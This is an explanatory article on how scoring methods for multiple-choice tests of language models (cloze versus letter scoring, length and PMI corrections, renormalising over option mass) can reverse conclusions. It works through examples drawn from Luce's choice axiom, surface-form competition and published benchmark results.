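# How restricting or changing the answer options alters conclusions from multiple-choice tests of language models

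## How a multiple-choice question is scored, and what rescaling the probabilities can change

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a piece of text. In a multiple-choice test, an evaluator gives the model a question, chooses a short list of candidate answers, and records the probability the model assigns to each. Researchers use such tests to measure a model's knowledge, to compare models, and to infer a model's preferences or the opinions it expresses.

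The listed answers are a tiny part of what the model could write. Evaluators usually ignore the rest, and often rescale the probabilities of the listed answers so that they sum to one. Most of the time this does no harm, but sometimes changing the list or the rescaling reverses a conclusion. The reversal may come from the arithmetic alone, with no difference in the model. The new list may effectively change the question, so that a different answer is to be expected. Or the model may have no stable ordering of the options, which would undermine the claim that it prefers one of them.

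Multiple-choice tests are popular because free-form answers are hard to score automatically. People can express one idea in many wordings, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the models being tested. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used software library for testing models, call this the Key Problem in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). A fixed list of answers avoids the problem because a machine can check which one came out on top, but the result then depends partly on which answers are listed.

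### From tokens to the probability of an answer

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

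P(i | x) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

Here x is the prompt (all the text so far), uᵢ is the logit of token i given x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the distribution is. Near zero, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, and at high temperatures the probabilities even out. Every token gets a nonzero probability. At a given temperature, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, since the denominator is the same for both.

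An answer of several tokens gets the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

P(a | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose a model splits "quartz" into "qu" and "artz", and after some question gives "qu" a probability of 0.02 and "artz" a probability of 0.5 if it follows "qu". The raw answer probability of "quartz" is the product of the two, 0.01. Evaluators mostly use the logarithm of this product, the log-likelihood ℓ = log P(a | x), because it turns the multiplication into a sum. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

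### One question, three ways of scoring it

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, uses a question from a set of school science problems: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. An evaluator can put the question to a model in at least three forms.

| Method | What the prompt contains | What the evaluator scores |
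|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | The question, then "Answer:" | The words "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz", each as a continuation |
| Letter scoring | The question, the four answers with the labels A to D, then "Answer:" | The letters A, B, C and D |
| Hybrid scoring | The question, the four answers without labels, then "Answer:" | The four words, as in cloze scoring |

Cloze scoring looks odd to a human because the model never sees the alternative answers. In the example, the prompt refers to "the following materials" when none follow. According to Gu and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3 introduced the method in 2020 because predicting a letter is not a natural task for a model trained to continue ordinary text, and they got much better results by asking the model to complete the answer. The method cannot handle answers such as "none of the above", which are meaningless without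 the other options.

Letter scoring uses the format of an exam paper, so the model has to work out which answer is right and then match it to a label. Small models often cannot do the matching, even when they have some grasp of the content. Spacing can also cause problems, because most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each label in the list so that it matches the letter the model must produce.

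The effect of the form varies from model to model. On the Challenge part of the same science benchmark, Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B rose from 50 per cent with cloze scoring to 72 per cent with a letter-style prompt, while Falcon-7B fell from 40 per cent to 26 per cent, about the score expected from guessing.

### Correcting for length and for common words

Ranking answers by log-likelihood alone favours short ones, and it favours words that are likely whatever the question. Evaluators have two standard remedies. Length normalisation divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens or characters in the answer:

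s = ℓ / (number of characters)

PMI scoring, short for pointwise mutual information, compares the answer's probability after the question with its probability without the question:

s = log P(a | x) − log P(a | u)

where u is a neutral prompt. Gu and colleagues use the single word "Answer:" for u. A high PMI score means that the question made the answer much more likely than it would otherwise have been.

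A hypothetical example using the Earth's-core question shows how much these corrections can change the scores. With cloze scoring, a model gives the right answer, "iron", a raw probability of 0.15 and "magma" 0.12.

| Answer | Raw probability | Renormalised probability | Log-probability per character | Probability after "Answer:" alone | PMI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iron | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.47 | 0.0003 | 6.2 |
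| magma | 0.12 | 0.40 | −0.42 | 0.0001 | 7.1 |
| basalt | 0.02 | 0.07 | −0.65 | 0.00005 | 6.0 |
| quartz | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.77 | 0.00005 | 5.3 |

Scored by raw probability, the model's answer is "iron". Per-character scoring changes it to "magma", because it adjusts for length and "magma" is one letter longer. PMI scoring also selects "magma", because "iron" is the more common word and the question raised its probability by a smaller factor. Here both corrections turn a right answer into a wrong one, but with other numbers they could do the opposite.

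No single correction is best on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared four variants, including no correction, on 15 models. Dividing by the number of characters gave the best accuracy for 87 per cent of the models on the Easy part of the science benchmark, while PMI was best for two thirds of them on the Challenge part and for all of them on OpenBookQA, another science set. They therefore specify one variant for each benchmark, which makes scores comparable but leaves open which correction comes closest to what a model "really" answers.

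### Option mass and the three metrics

The third column of that table, the renormalised probability, comes from a simple division. Add up the raw probabilities of the listed answers to get the option mass:

M = P(a₁ | x) + P(a₂ | x) + … + P(aₙ | x)

and divide each answer's raw probability by it:

q(aᵢ) = P(aᵢ | x) / M

In the example, M is 0.30. The other 0.70 is the probability of everything else the model might have written after "Answer:", including "mostly iron", "It is iron" and nonsense. Buchanan and Foster call the same sum the "completeness index" and use it to measure how closely a model keeps to the options it was given. Softmax gives every token some probability, so at any positive temperature the index stays below one unless the experimenter blocks all the other tokens.

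In cloze and hybrid scoring, the raw probability of "iron" includes every continuation that begins with "iron", such as "iron and nickel". If both are answer options, the sum counts the longer answer twice, and M is no longer strictly a probability. This problem does not arise when the options are scored by single letters.

Three metrics build on these quantities. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, define them side by side for a question whose right answer has score s*:

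- Accuracy is 1 if s* is the highest score on the list and 0 otherwise.
- The renormalised probability of the right answer is exp(s*) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all listed answers.
- The raw answer probability is exp(s*), with no comparison to the alternatives.

The evaluator averages the chosen metric over all the questions. Accuracy is the easiest metric to interpret but also the coarsest. Qian and colleagues point out that when a model's probability for the right answer rises steadily during training, its accuracy doesn't improve until that answer becomes more probable than the others. The two probability metrics reflect the rise.

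The values exp(s) are ordinary probabilities only when s is the plain log-likelihood. With PMI scores, exp(s) can exceed one; for "magma" in the table it is 1,200. With per-character scores, the gaps between the options' shares shrink because the exponential is applied to an average per character. The share of "iron" drops from 0.50 to 0.28, barely above the 0.25 of a blind guess, although the model and the prompt are the same. A reader who finds "probability of the correct answer" in a results table needs to know which of these quantities it is.

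### Luce's choice axiom and Debreu's objection

Dividing an option's weight by the total weight on offer is an old idea in the study of human choice. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that each option i has a fixed positive strength vᵢ, and that a person facing a set S of options chooses i with probability

P(i | S) = vᵢ / (sum of the strengths of all options in S)

Becker and DeGroot (1974) write in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* that people choose options "with probabilities proportional to their strict utilities", provided no option is so much better than another that people pick it every time.

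Luce's rule has two consequences that matter for testing models. The first, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is that the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on which other options are offered. If A has strength 0.6 and B has strength 0.4, that ratio is always 3 to 2. The second, regularity, is that adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one. This holds under Luce's rule because a new option adds to the denominator and leaves the existing numerators unchanged. Regularity is a much weaker requirement than IIA, and a chooser can satisfy it while violating IIA.

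The economist Gérard Debreu found the weak spot within a year. His example, as Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, reports, concerned recordings: a Debussy quartet, a Beethoven symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor. Later writers turned it into a red bus and a blue bus. With the strengths above, A is the favourite at 0.6 against 0.4. Now add B′, an exact copy of B with the same strength of 0.4. Luce's rule gives

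P(A) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.43

P(B) + P(B′) = 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.57

A had a clear majority before B was copied, and now the two copies of B have a majority between them, although no preference has changed. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, state the prediction in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Under this prediction, an exact copy of B leaves the log-odds of A against B unchanged and lowers the log-odds of A against the two Bs together by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

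People do not seem to choose like this when they regard the copies as one thing. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) describes a traveller who chooses a bus over a train with probability 0.6 and does not care what colour the bus is. Offered three buses of different colours and the train, the traveller might well take each bus with probability 0.2 and the train still with probability 0.4. Luce's rule would lower the train's probability to 0.18. The traveller's choices violate IIA, since the odds of taking a given bus rather than the train fall from 3:2 to 1:2, but they are not unreasonable. Regularity still holds, because no option gained probability when the new buses were added.

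A violation of IIA is not by itself a sign of confusion, especially when the options are text. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that human preferences between messages cannot satisfy IIA, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it. Their example asks for a favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, each has a probability of one half. When "feline" is added, Luce's rule gives each of the three options one third, although a synonym for "cat" should not make dogs less popular. Psychologists have proposed other rules, such as elimination by aspects, under which the copies split the original's share and the other options keep theirs.

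### Rescaling within one prompt

Keep the prompt fixed, and rescaling is innocent in one important respect. Every listed answer has its raw probability divided by the same number M, so for any two answers

q(aᵢ) / q(aⱼ) = P(aᵢ | x) / P(aⱼ | x)

Rescaling divides every option's probability by the same total, so the top answer and the ratios between options don't change. Luce's axiom therefore holds automatically, with the raw probabilities as strengths. If an evaluator records the probabilities of A, B, C and D from a single prompt and then drops C and D from the calculation, the odds between A and B stay the same. Because this follows from the division alone, it is not evidence that the model has consistent preferences.

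Length normalisation and PMI scoring can change which answer scores highest, because they apply a different correction to each answer. In the Earth's-core table, those corrections caused the switch from "iron" to "magma", not the division by M.

Rescaling can also mislead when it preserves the order of the options. Suppose a model asked to choose between two policies gives A a probability of 0.015 and B 0.005, and puts the remaining 0.98 on declining to choose. Rescaling A and B to sum to 1 gives A 75 per cent. Reporting only that figure makes a model that nearly always declines appear to have a marked preference for A.

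### How rescaling can reverse two models

Because models differ in option mass, rescaling can change which one scores higher. For example, on a question with one right answer and three distractors, model X might give the right answer a raw probability of 0.30 and each distractor 0.10, while model Y gives the right answer 0.10 and the three distractors 0.02 in total.

| | Right answer | All distractors | Option mass | Right answer after rescaling |
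|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model Y | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

X gives the right answer three times the raw probability that Y does, but after rescaling, Y scores well above X. Accuracy is the same for both because each model ranks the right answer first. If most questions in a benchmark are like this one, rescaling also reverses the order of the models' average scores.

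The renormalised probability is the raw probability divided by the option mass M, so the two metrics rank a pair of models differently whenever the model with the higher raw probability leads by a larger factor in option mass than in raw probability. Here, X has three times the raw probability of Y and five times the option mass. The same reversal can occur between two stages of one model's training. If Y were an early version and X a later one, the raw probability of the right answer would have tripled while the renormalised probability fell from 0.83 to 0.50, and a developer who saw only the latter might conclude that training was making the model worse.

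Both metrics are valid, and whether X or Y is better depends on what the test is meant to measure. The renormalised score measures how well a model separates the right answer from the particular wrong answers offered, and Y does better on it. The raw score measures how likely the model is to produce the right answer in exactly the given wording. This is closer to what a user would see, but it penalises a model that spreads its probability over several good phrasings of the same answer.

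### Adding a distractor when the model scores each answer alone

In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, so adding a distractor doesn't change the raw probability, per-character score or PMI score of any other answer. The model is marked correct if the right answer scores higher than every other option. Adding a distractor gives the right answer one more option to outscore, so accuracy can only fall or stay the same. The renormalised probability of the right answer always falls, even if only slightly.

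Adding distractors can change how models rank as well as make the test harder. Suppose model X gets 80 of 100 questions right and model Y gets 70. An evaluator then adds one distractor to each question. X gives the new distractor more probability than the right answer on 30 of the 80 questions it had right, and Y does so on only 5 of its 70. X now scores 50 and Y scores 65.

Both models obey Luce's axiom throughout, since the ratio between the probabilities of any two old answers stays the same in each model. The ranking reversed because X happened to give the new distractors more probability than Y did, so an evaluator would be wrong to conclude from the reversal that either model is inconsistent. The reversal does show that "X knows more than Y" was a claim about one set of wrong answers, and a test with different wrong answers may support the opposite claim without contradiction.

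Debreu's arithmetic applies fully to cloze scoring. Adding an equally probable paraphrase of a wrong answer lowers the right answer's renormalised probability, because the two wrong answers together take a larger share than the original did alone. This happens even though the paraphrase adds no new idea to the list.

### Adding an option to a list that the model reads

In letter scoring and hybrid scoring, however, the list of options is part of the prompt, so adding an option changes the prompt x into another prompt, x′. The model computes a fresh set of logits for x′, and the softmax formula does not relate the gap between A and B under x′ to the gap under x. Buchanan and Foster state that the odds between two options are fixed within one prompt, but that whether they stay the same between a shorter and a longer menu is an empirical question. They describe axioms requiring constant odds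 across menus as "not mechanical consequences of the architecture".

A model might assign 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B when given two options, then 0.40 to A, 0.45 to B and 0.15 to C when given a third. Its answer switches from A to B even though C receives little probability. This violates IIA because the ratio of A's probability to B's changes, from above one to below one. It does not violate regularity, because neither A nor B gained probability. If B had risen to 0.50, regularity would have failed too, and neither fixed strengths nor copies dividing a share between them could explain the probabilities. People sometimes violate regularity when a clearly inferior version of one option is added, which is called the attraction effect.

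Letter scoring also lacks cloze scoring's guarantee that an extra distractor cannot raise accuracy. The distractor could help, for instance by making clear what kind of answer is expected.

A model should sometimes change its answer when an option is added. If "iron and nickel" is added to the Earth's-core list, a well-informed model should move away from "iron", because the longer answer is more accurate and the task is to choose the best item on the list. Adding "none of the above" means every other option has to meet a stricter standard. In such cases the new option changes the question. A shift is suspicious when the added option carries no information about the others, such as a news category in a list of banking requests, but still changes the odds between them.

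Rajput and colleagues found that adding one option shifted the odds by at most about 0.03 nats in a model that scored each option separately, but by 0.7 to 1.1 nats in a model given the whole list of options in its prompt.

### Answers, rankings and preferences

People speak of a result "reversing" in several senses, and the evidence for one does not carry over to another.

A model's answer reverses when its top option changes. Under a fixed prompt, dividing each option's probability by the total for all the options cannot change which one is on top. Correcting for length or common words can reverse the answer, as can adding a new option.

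The order of two models' average scores can reverse without either model changing any answer, as the numbers for X and Y show. This kind of reversal matters most to developers, who often train several small models on different data and keep the data that produced the best one. Qian and colleagues ranked six such models under two plausible evaluation set-ups and got largely opposite orders. The set-ups differ in the form of the question, the length correction, the metric and the way of averaging over tasks, so the result shows that the choice of set-up matters but not which of these differences changed the order.

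When researchers infer a preference from a model's answers, the reversal is in their conclusion about the model, which may depend on more than the top answer. In Debreu's example, A is still the most probable single option after the copy of B is added, at 0.43 against 0.29 for each B. A researcher who looks at the top option reports a preference for A, while one who adds up the probabilities of options with the same content reports a majority for B. Both calculations are correct and use the same strengths. If the model had read the list in its prompt, however, the added option could also have changed the strengths, and the researchers would need another experiment to tell whether the model had ranked A and B consistently.

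### Where evaluators use these methods in 2026

Token probabilities are still the standard way to test base models, which have been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Gu and colleagues note that tasks requiring written solutions tend to give less informative results for small base models and early in training. Qian and colleagues scored models of 2 billion parameters at 11 points in their training, from 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. Of the set-ups they compared at that size, cloze scoring with raw answer probability tracked progress most steadily. Letter scoring and accuracy became more informative in models of 7 billion parameters and above.

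Researchers also read the probabilities of answer labels when they give language models opinion surveys or study preferences. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single token. For models with published weights, they read the logits of the labels directly.

Commercial decision services also supply option probabilities to everyday software. The service that Rajput and colleagues tested takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. Customers set thresholds on these probabilities and compare them between calls, which makes sense only if an option's probability does not depend on the other options on the list.

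For most of the leading commercial models, evaluators have to work from written answers because, as Biderman and colleagues observe, many providers do not disclose token probabilities. Extracting an answer from free text also introduces errors. Buchanan and Foster asked the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each question many times and counted the replies.

Counting replies still involves rescaling if some replies are discarded. Buchanan and Foster estimated preferences only from valid replies, those that named A or B, which amounts to dividing by the option mass. If a model answers A in 45 of 100 trials, B in 15, and something else in 40, A's share is 45 of the 60 valid replies, or 75 per cent. A model that writes out its answer normally has the options in its prompt, so its choice between A and B may also depend on the other options listed.

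## Several wordings of one answer: when probability outside the list matters

CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, includes a question about what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a language model that sees the question without the options is far more likely to write "bathtub". That is also a good answer, but cloze scoring gives the model no credit for it because it isn't on the list, and "puddle" can score higher than "whirlpool bath" just because it is the more common word.

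Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, used this question to explain why the most probable listed answer is sometimes wrong. A surface form is a particular string of words, and most ideas have many. The probabilities of all strings sum to one, so any probability a model assigns to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". They hypothesize that cloze scoring therefore underestimates models' knowledge, especially when the benchmark words the right answer in a rare way. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" more probability than "Canada". If the list has "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", "Canada" gets more probability. Both results come from the same probability distribution, so the reversal reflects the change in wording and doesn't show that the model's ordering of the two countries is unstable.

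### Deriving domain-conditional PMI

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that is a version of PMI scoring. The numbers below for the bath question are invented to illustrate how it is meant to work. The third column gives each answer's probability after the question, and the fourth gives its probability after a short neutral prompt, "? the answer is:".

| Answer | Listed? | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio | PMI score (log of ratio) |
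|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bathtub | no | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 2,000 | 7.6 |
| whirlpool bath | yes | 0.004 | 0.000002 | 2,000 | 7.6 |
| puddle | yes | 0.010 | 0.00002 | 500 | 6.2 |
| cup | yes | 0.006 | 0.00006 | 100 | 4.6 |
| coffee cup | yes | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 100 | 4.6 |

"Puddle" has the highest raw probability. The probability of "whirlpool bath" equals the probability of the idea in either wording multiplied by the share of that probability that goes to this wording.

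After the question: 0.404 × 0.0099 = 0.004

After the neutral prompt: 0.000202 × 0.0099 = 0.000002

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the wording's share, 0.0099, and leaves 2,000, the factor by which the question raised the probability of the whole idea. The rare wording no longer lowers the answer's score, and "whirlpool bath" scores highest. The share cancels only if it is the same under both prompts, which nobody can guarantee for a real model.

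Holtzman and colleagues reach the formula from the definition of pointwise mutual information, which has two equivalent forms:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(y | x) / P(y)] = log [P(x | y) / P(x)]

Here x is the question and y is an answer. P(x) is the same for every answer, so ranking answers by PMI is the same as ranking them by P(x | y), the probability of the question if the answer came first. Every option is then scored on the probability of the same string, so an answer's synonyms don't lower its score.

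*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) gives a toy example in which a language has only three words, "dog", "puppy" and "cat", and the question "Who barks?" lists "dog" and "cat" as options. After the question, the model assigns probability 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat", so "cat" wins. Without the question, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Dividing each word's probability with the question by its probability without it gives 1.5 for "dog" and 0.67 for "cat", so "dog" wins by a factor of 2.25. Scoring the question after each answer favours "dog" by the same factor, because the question has probability 0.9 after "dog" and 0.4 after "cat".

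The last step concerns P(y), the probability of an answer with nothing before it. Models rarely have to produce answer fragments without context, and Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(y) varied wildly. They replaced P(y) with the answer's probability after a few words typical of the task, such as "because" when the task is to find a cause. The result, domain-conditional PMI, is the PMI formula from the previous section with those words as the neutral prompt.

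The toy case shows one weakness of PMI scoring, which is that the calculation never uses the probability of "puppy". If the third word were "fish", the scores of "dog" and "cat" would not change, and "dog" would still win even though no synonym had taken probability from it. PMI scoring uses how common each listed answer is as a sign of whether it has lost probability to other wordings, but does not measure that loss.

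### The first results, on GPT-2 and GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3 on 16 test sets drawn from 13 datasets, without showing the models any solved examples. PMI scoring was best or tied for best on 62.5 to 87 per cent of the test sets, depending on the model. The following accuracies, in per cent, are for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. ARC is the school science benchmark with the Earth's-core question, COPA is about causes and effects, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

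| Benchmark | Raw probability | Log-probability per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

PMI scoring greatly improves results on OpenBookQA but greatly worsens them on ARC Easy. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases, which PMI scoring penalises because they are likely in any context. In HellaSwag, the wrong endings are often strange even without the context, so dividing by an ending's own probability discards useful evidence.

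Higher accuracy doesn't prove that competition between wordings was the cause, so Holtzman and colleagues tested this by flipping the items in COPA. The original item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". The flipped item has two beginnings, "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and the same continuation, "the bar closed", is scored after each. In the original form, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20. In the flipped form, the continuation scored about −12 with either time.

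That is good evidence for this item, but the results for the whole dataset give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that competition was the main cause. All three scoring methods had identical accuracy on the flipped items because they differ only in how they adjust for the continuation, and each flipped item had only one continuation. It is more informative to compare the accuracy of raw probability scoring before and after flipping. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest (85.2 to 83.6). Perhaps the flipped sentences were less natural, and this hid a real gain. But if competition were causing raw scoring to miss many right answers, removing it should have raised accuracy for more of the models.

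### When outside probability cannot change the answer

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, looked for a way to measure the competition itself. For each listed answer a, take the total probability of every string with the same meaning and subtract the probability of a. Then add up the differences:

SFC = Σ [P(all wordings of a | x) − P(a | x)]

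No one can compute this directly, because no one has a complete list of the wordings. It does have a ceiling, though. All the probability that other wordings could have taken lies outside the list, so with option mass M,

0 ≤ SFC ≤ 1 − M

The ceiling leads to a simple test. Competition cannot have changed the model's answer if

1 − M < P(top listed answer) − P(second listed answer)

Wiegreffe and colleagues give a two-option example in which "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, a gap of 0.20. The option mass is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for answers outside the list. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise "puddle" only to 0.45, still below 0.55.

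The condition fails if "puddle" has 0.35 and "whirlpool bath" has 0.30, because the 0.35 outside the list exceeds the gap of 0.05. If 0.20 of that outside probability is on "bathtub", the two wordings for a bath have 0.50 together, and the bath should have been the answer. If the outside probability is instead on "I don't know" and irrelevant text, "puddle" is the model's answer however the wordings are counted. Meeting the condition therefore rules out an error from competition between wordings, but an answer that fails it may still be right.

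Cloze scoring almost never meets the condition. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on CommonsenseQA with no solved examples in the prompt. No question met the condition for five of the models, and 3.4 per cent of questions did for the sixth.

### Raising option mass

An evaluator can often raise the probability a model gives to the listed answers by showing them in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared cloze, hybrid and letter scoring, each with zero to eight solved examples in the prompt. Three of their models, OPT 30B and two sizes of GPT-3 (curie and davinci), were trained only to continue text. The other three, davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5 XXL, were also trained to follow instructions. They tested the models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

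The next table shows how results on CommonsenseQA changed when the evaluators switched from cloze to hybrid scoring, with one solved example in the prompt. All figures are percentages, and the third column is the share of questions that met the condition above.

| Model | Option mass | Outside probability harmless | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 2 → 76 | 0 → 29 | 57 → 35 |
| curie | 2 → 71 | 0 → 28 | 52 → 38 |
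| davinci | 5 → 86 | 2 → 62 | 63 → 51 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 6 → 84 | 3 → 69 | 65 → 61 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 10 → 99 | 5 → 99 | 69 → 88 |
| text-davinci-003 | 14 → 93 | 12 → 93 | 71 → 80 |

On CommonsenseQA, option mass rose steeply for every model, but four of the six became less accurate. OPT 30B and curie also lost accuracy on MMLU, while davinci's accuracy stayed level on MMLU and rose on OpenBookQA. Only FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 became more accurate on all three benchmarks. FLAN-T5's training had included CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, which makes its gains there less impressive, but its accuracy on MMLU also rose, from 34 to 53 per cent.

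A further experiment explains why option mass and accuracy diverge. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the models the MMLU options without the question, and average option mass rose from zero to 67 per cent. Adding the question raised option mass by only 3 points but accuracy by 12. Option mass mostly measures whether a model can identify which strings count as answers. The model needs the question to choose well among them, and the unfamiliar layout may hinder a weaker model more than it helps.

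Sometimes the missing probability is on answers to a different question, not on synonyms. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how many of a hundred readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. The prompt quoted the question along with its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models started to answer the quoted question. Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was one of those letters on 118 of 120 items, and the median option mass of the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵.

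Rescaling the five numbers still produced a plausible-looking forecast for every item. Guo and colleagues checked the forecasts with the AUC, the chance that a case the reader got right has a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, it was 0.49, no better than chance. When they started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the median option mass rose above one half on all nine models tested this way. The average AUC for the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.62, with the options and rescaling unchanged.

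Rescaled scores can still be informative when option mass is low. Guo and colleagues also examined a software library that estimates a model's confidence by asking the model whether its own answer is true and reading the probability of "True". On MMLU, "True" and "False" together had a median mass of at most about 10⁻¹⁰ on the Qwen3 models, and the raw probability of "True" predicted correctness no better than chance. Dividing it by their combined probability raised the AUC to 0.66, and to 0.86 on a set of trivia questions.

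### Why rescaling cannot restore the lost probability

Rescaling helps when the evidence lies in the ratio between the listed answers, but competition between wordings distorts that ratio. In the first table of this section, the four listed answers have an option mass of 0.021. Dividing their probabilities by this mass gives "puddle" 0.48 and "whirlpool bath" 0.19, the same order as before. In effect, the division distributes the missing 0.979 among the listed answers in proportion to their original probabilities, so "puddle" gets the largest share, even though 0.40 of the missing probability was on "bathtub".

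To actually fix this, an evaluator would have to add the 0.40 to "whirlpool bath", which requires knowing which unlisted strings belong with which listed answer. This is feasible when the variants differ only trivially. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes a questionnaire study that adds each reply's probabilities with and without a leading space. A reply with two variants at 0.25 each then scores higher than a reply with one variant at 0.40, even though a model that always writes its most probable token would produce the second. Wiegreffe and colleagues say that for answers in ordinary words, the full set of synonyms is rarely known.

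### What PMI scoring gives up

PMI scoring does not need a list of synonyms, but its scores are ratios rather than probabilities. Converting them into probabilities would require summing the ratios over every possible string, which takes far too much computation, and models' estimates for very rare strings are unreliable. An evaluator who uses PMI scores therefore has no option mass to report and cannot apply the harmlessness condition to them.

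PMI scoring can also overturn answers that competition could not have affected. Suppose a question asks what cows drink, and the options are "water" and "nectar". A model gives "water" a probability of 0.80 after the question and 0.02 after the neutral prompt, a ratio of 40. It gives "nectar" 0.01 and 0.0001, a ratio of 100, so PMI scoring picks "nectar". But "water" leads by 0.79 and only 0.19 of the probability lies outside the list, so "nectar" would still trail even if all of that 0.19 belonged to its synonyms. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the general problem as a new competition between questions, in which an answer that is right for many questions gets a lower PMI score on each of them.

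In experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, PMI scoring raised accuracy in nearly every comparison under cloze scoring, usually by a few points and on OpenBookQA by more than 20. When the prompt included the options, PMI scoring often lowered accuracy substantially. On MMLU with letter scoring and one solved example, text-davinci-003 fell from 65 to 53 per cent. This may be partly because the neutral prompt does not contain the options, so the ratio also includes the boost an answer gets from appearing in the prompt, which is probably largest for rare phrases. But adding the options to the neutral prompt made the results worse. They recommend cloze scoring with PMI for models that have only learned to continue text, and letter scoring without it for models trained to follow instructions.

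### PMI scoring in 2025 and 2026

PMI scoring is still used as a correction for particular benchmarks. Gu and colleagues prescribe it for ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA because the answers there tend to contain unexpected phrases, such as "whirlpool bath". It was not the best correction for any of their 15 models on ARC Easy or HellaSwag. Those are two of the three datasets on which Holtzman and colleagues had seen it do worse than other methods, and the third is BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports results with PMI on the three benchmarks for which Gu and colleagues prescribe it, and per-character scores on most others.

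The correction is also used for flow language models, a newer kind of model that turns noise into text instead of predicting one token after another. According to *SwaFlow* (2026), the uncorrected scores of these models mainly reflect how easily a model recovers each token from noise, whatever the question. Subtracting the score under a prompt of blank filler removes most of this effect. The study scores comparable token-by-token models by uncorrected likelihood per token, so comparing the two kinds of model also means comparing two scoring rules.

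In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only about 60 per cent of the time. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar variation on questions about irony, metaphor and other indirect language. When rules disagree this often, a report that "the model chose B" needs to name the rule used. The 2026 study fixed PMI as its main rule in advance. Fixing a rule beforehand stops researchers from picking the one that gives the most flattering result, but it doesn't show that the rule is the right one.

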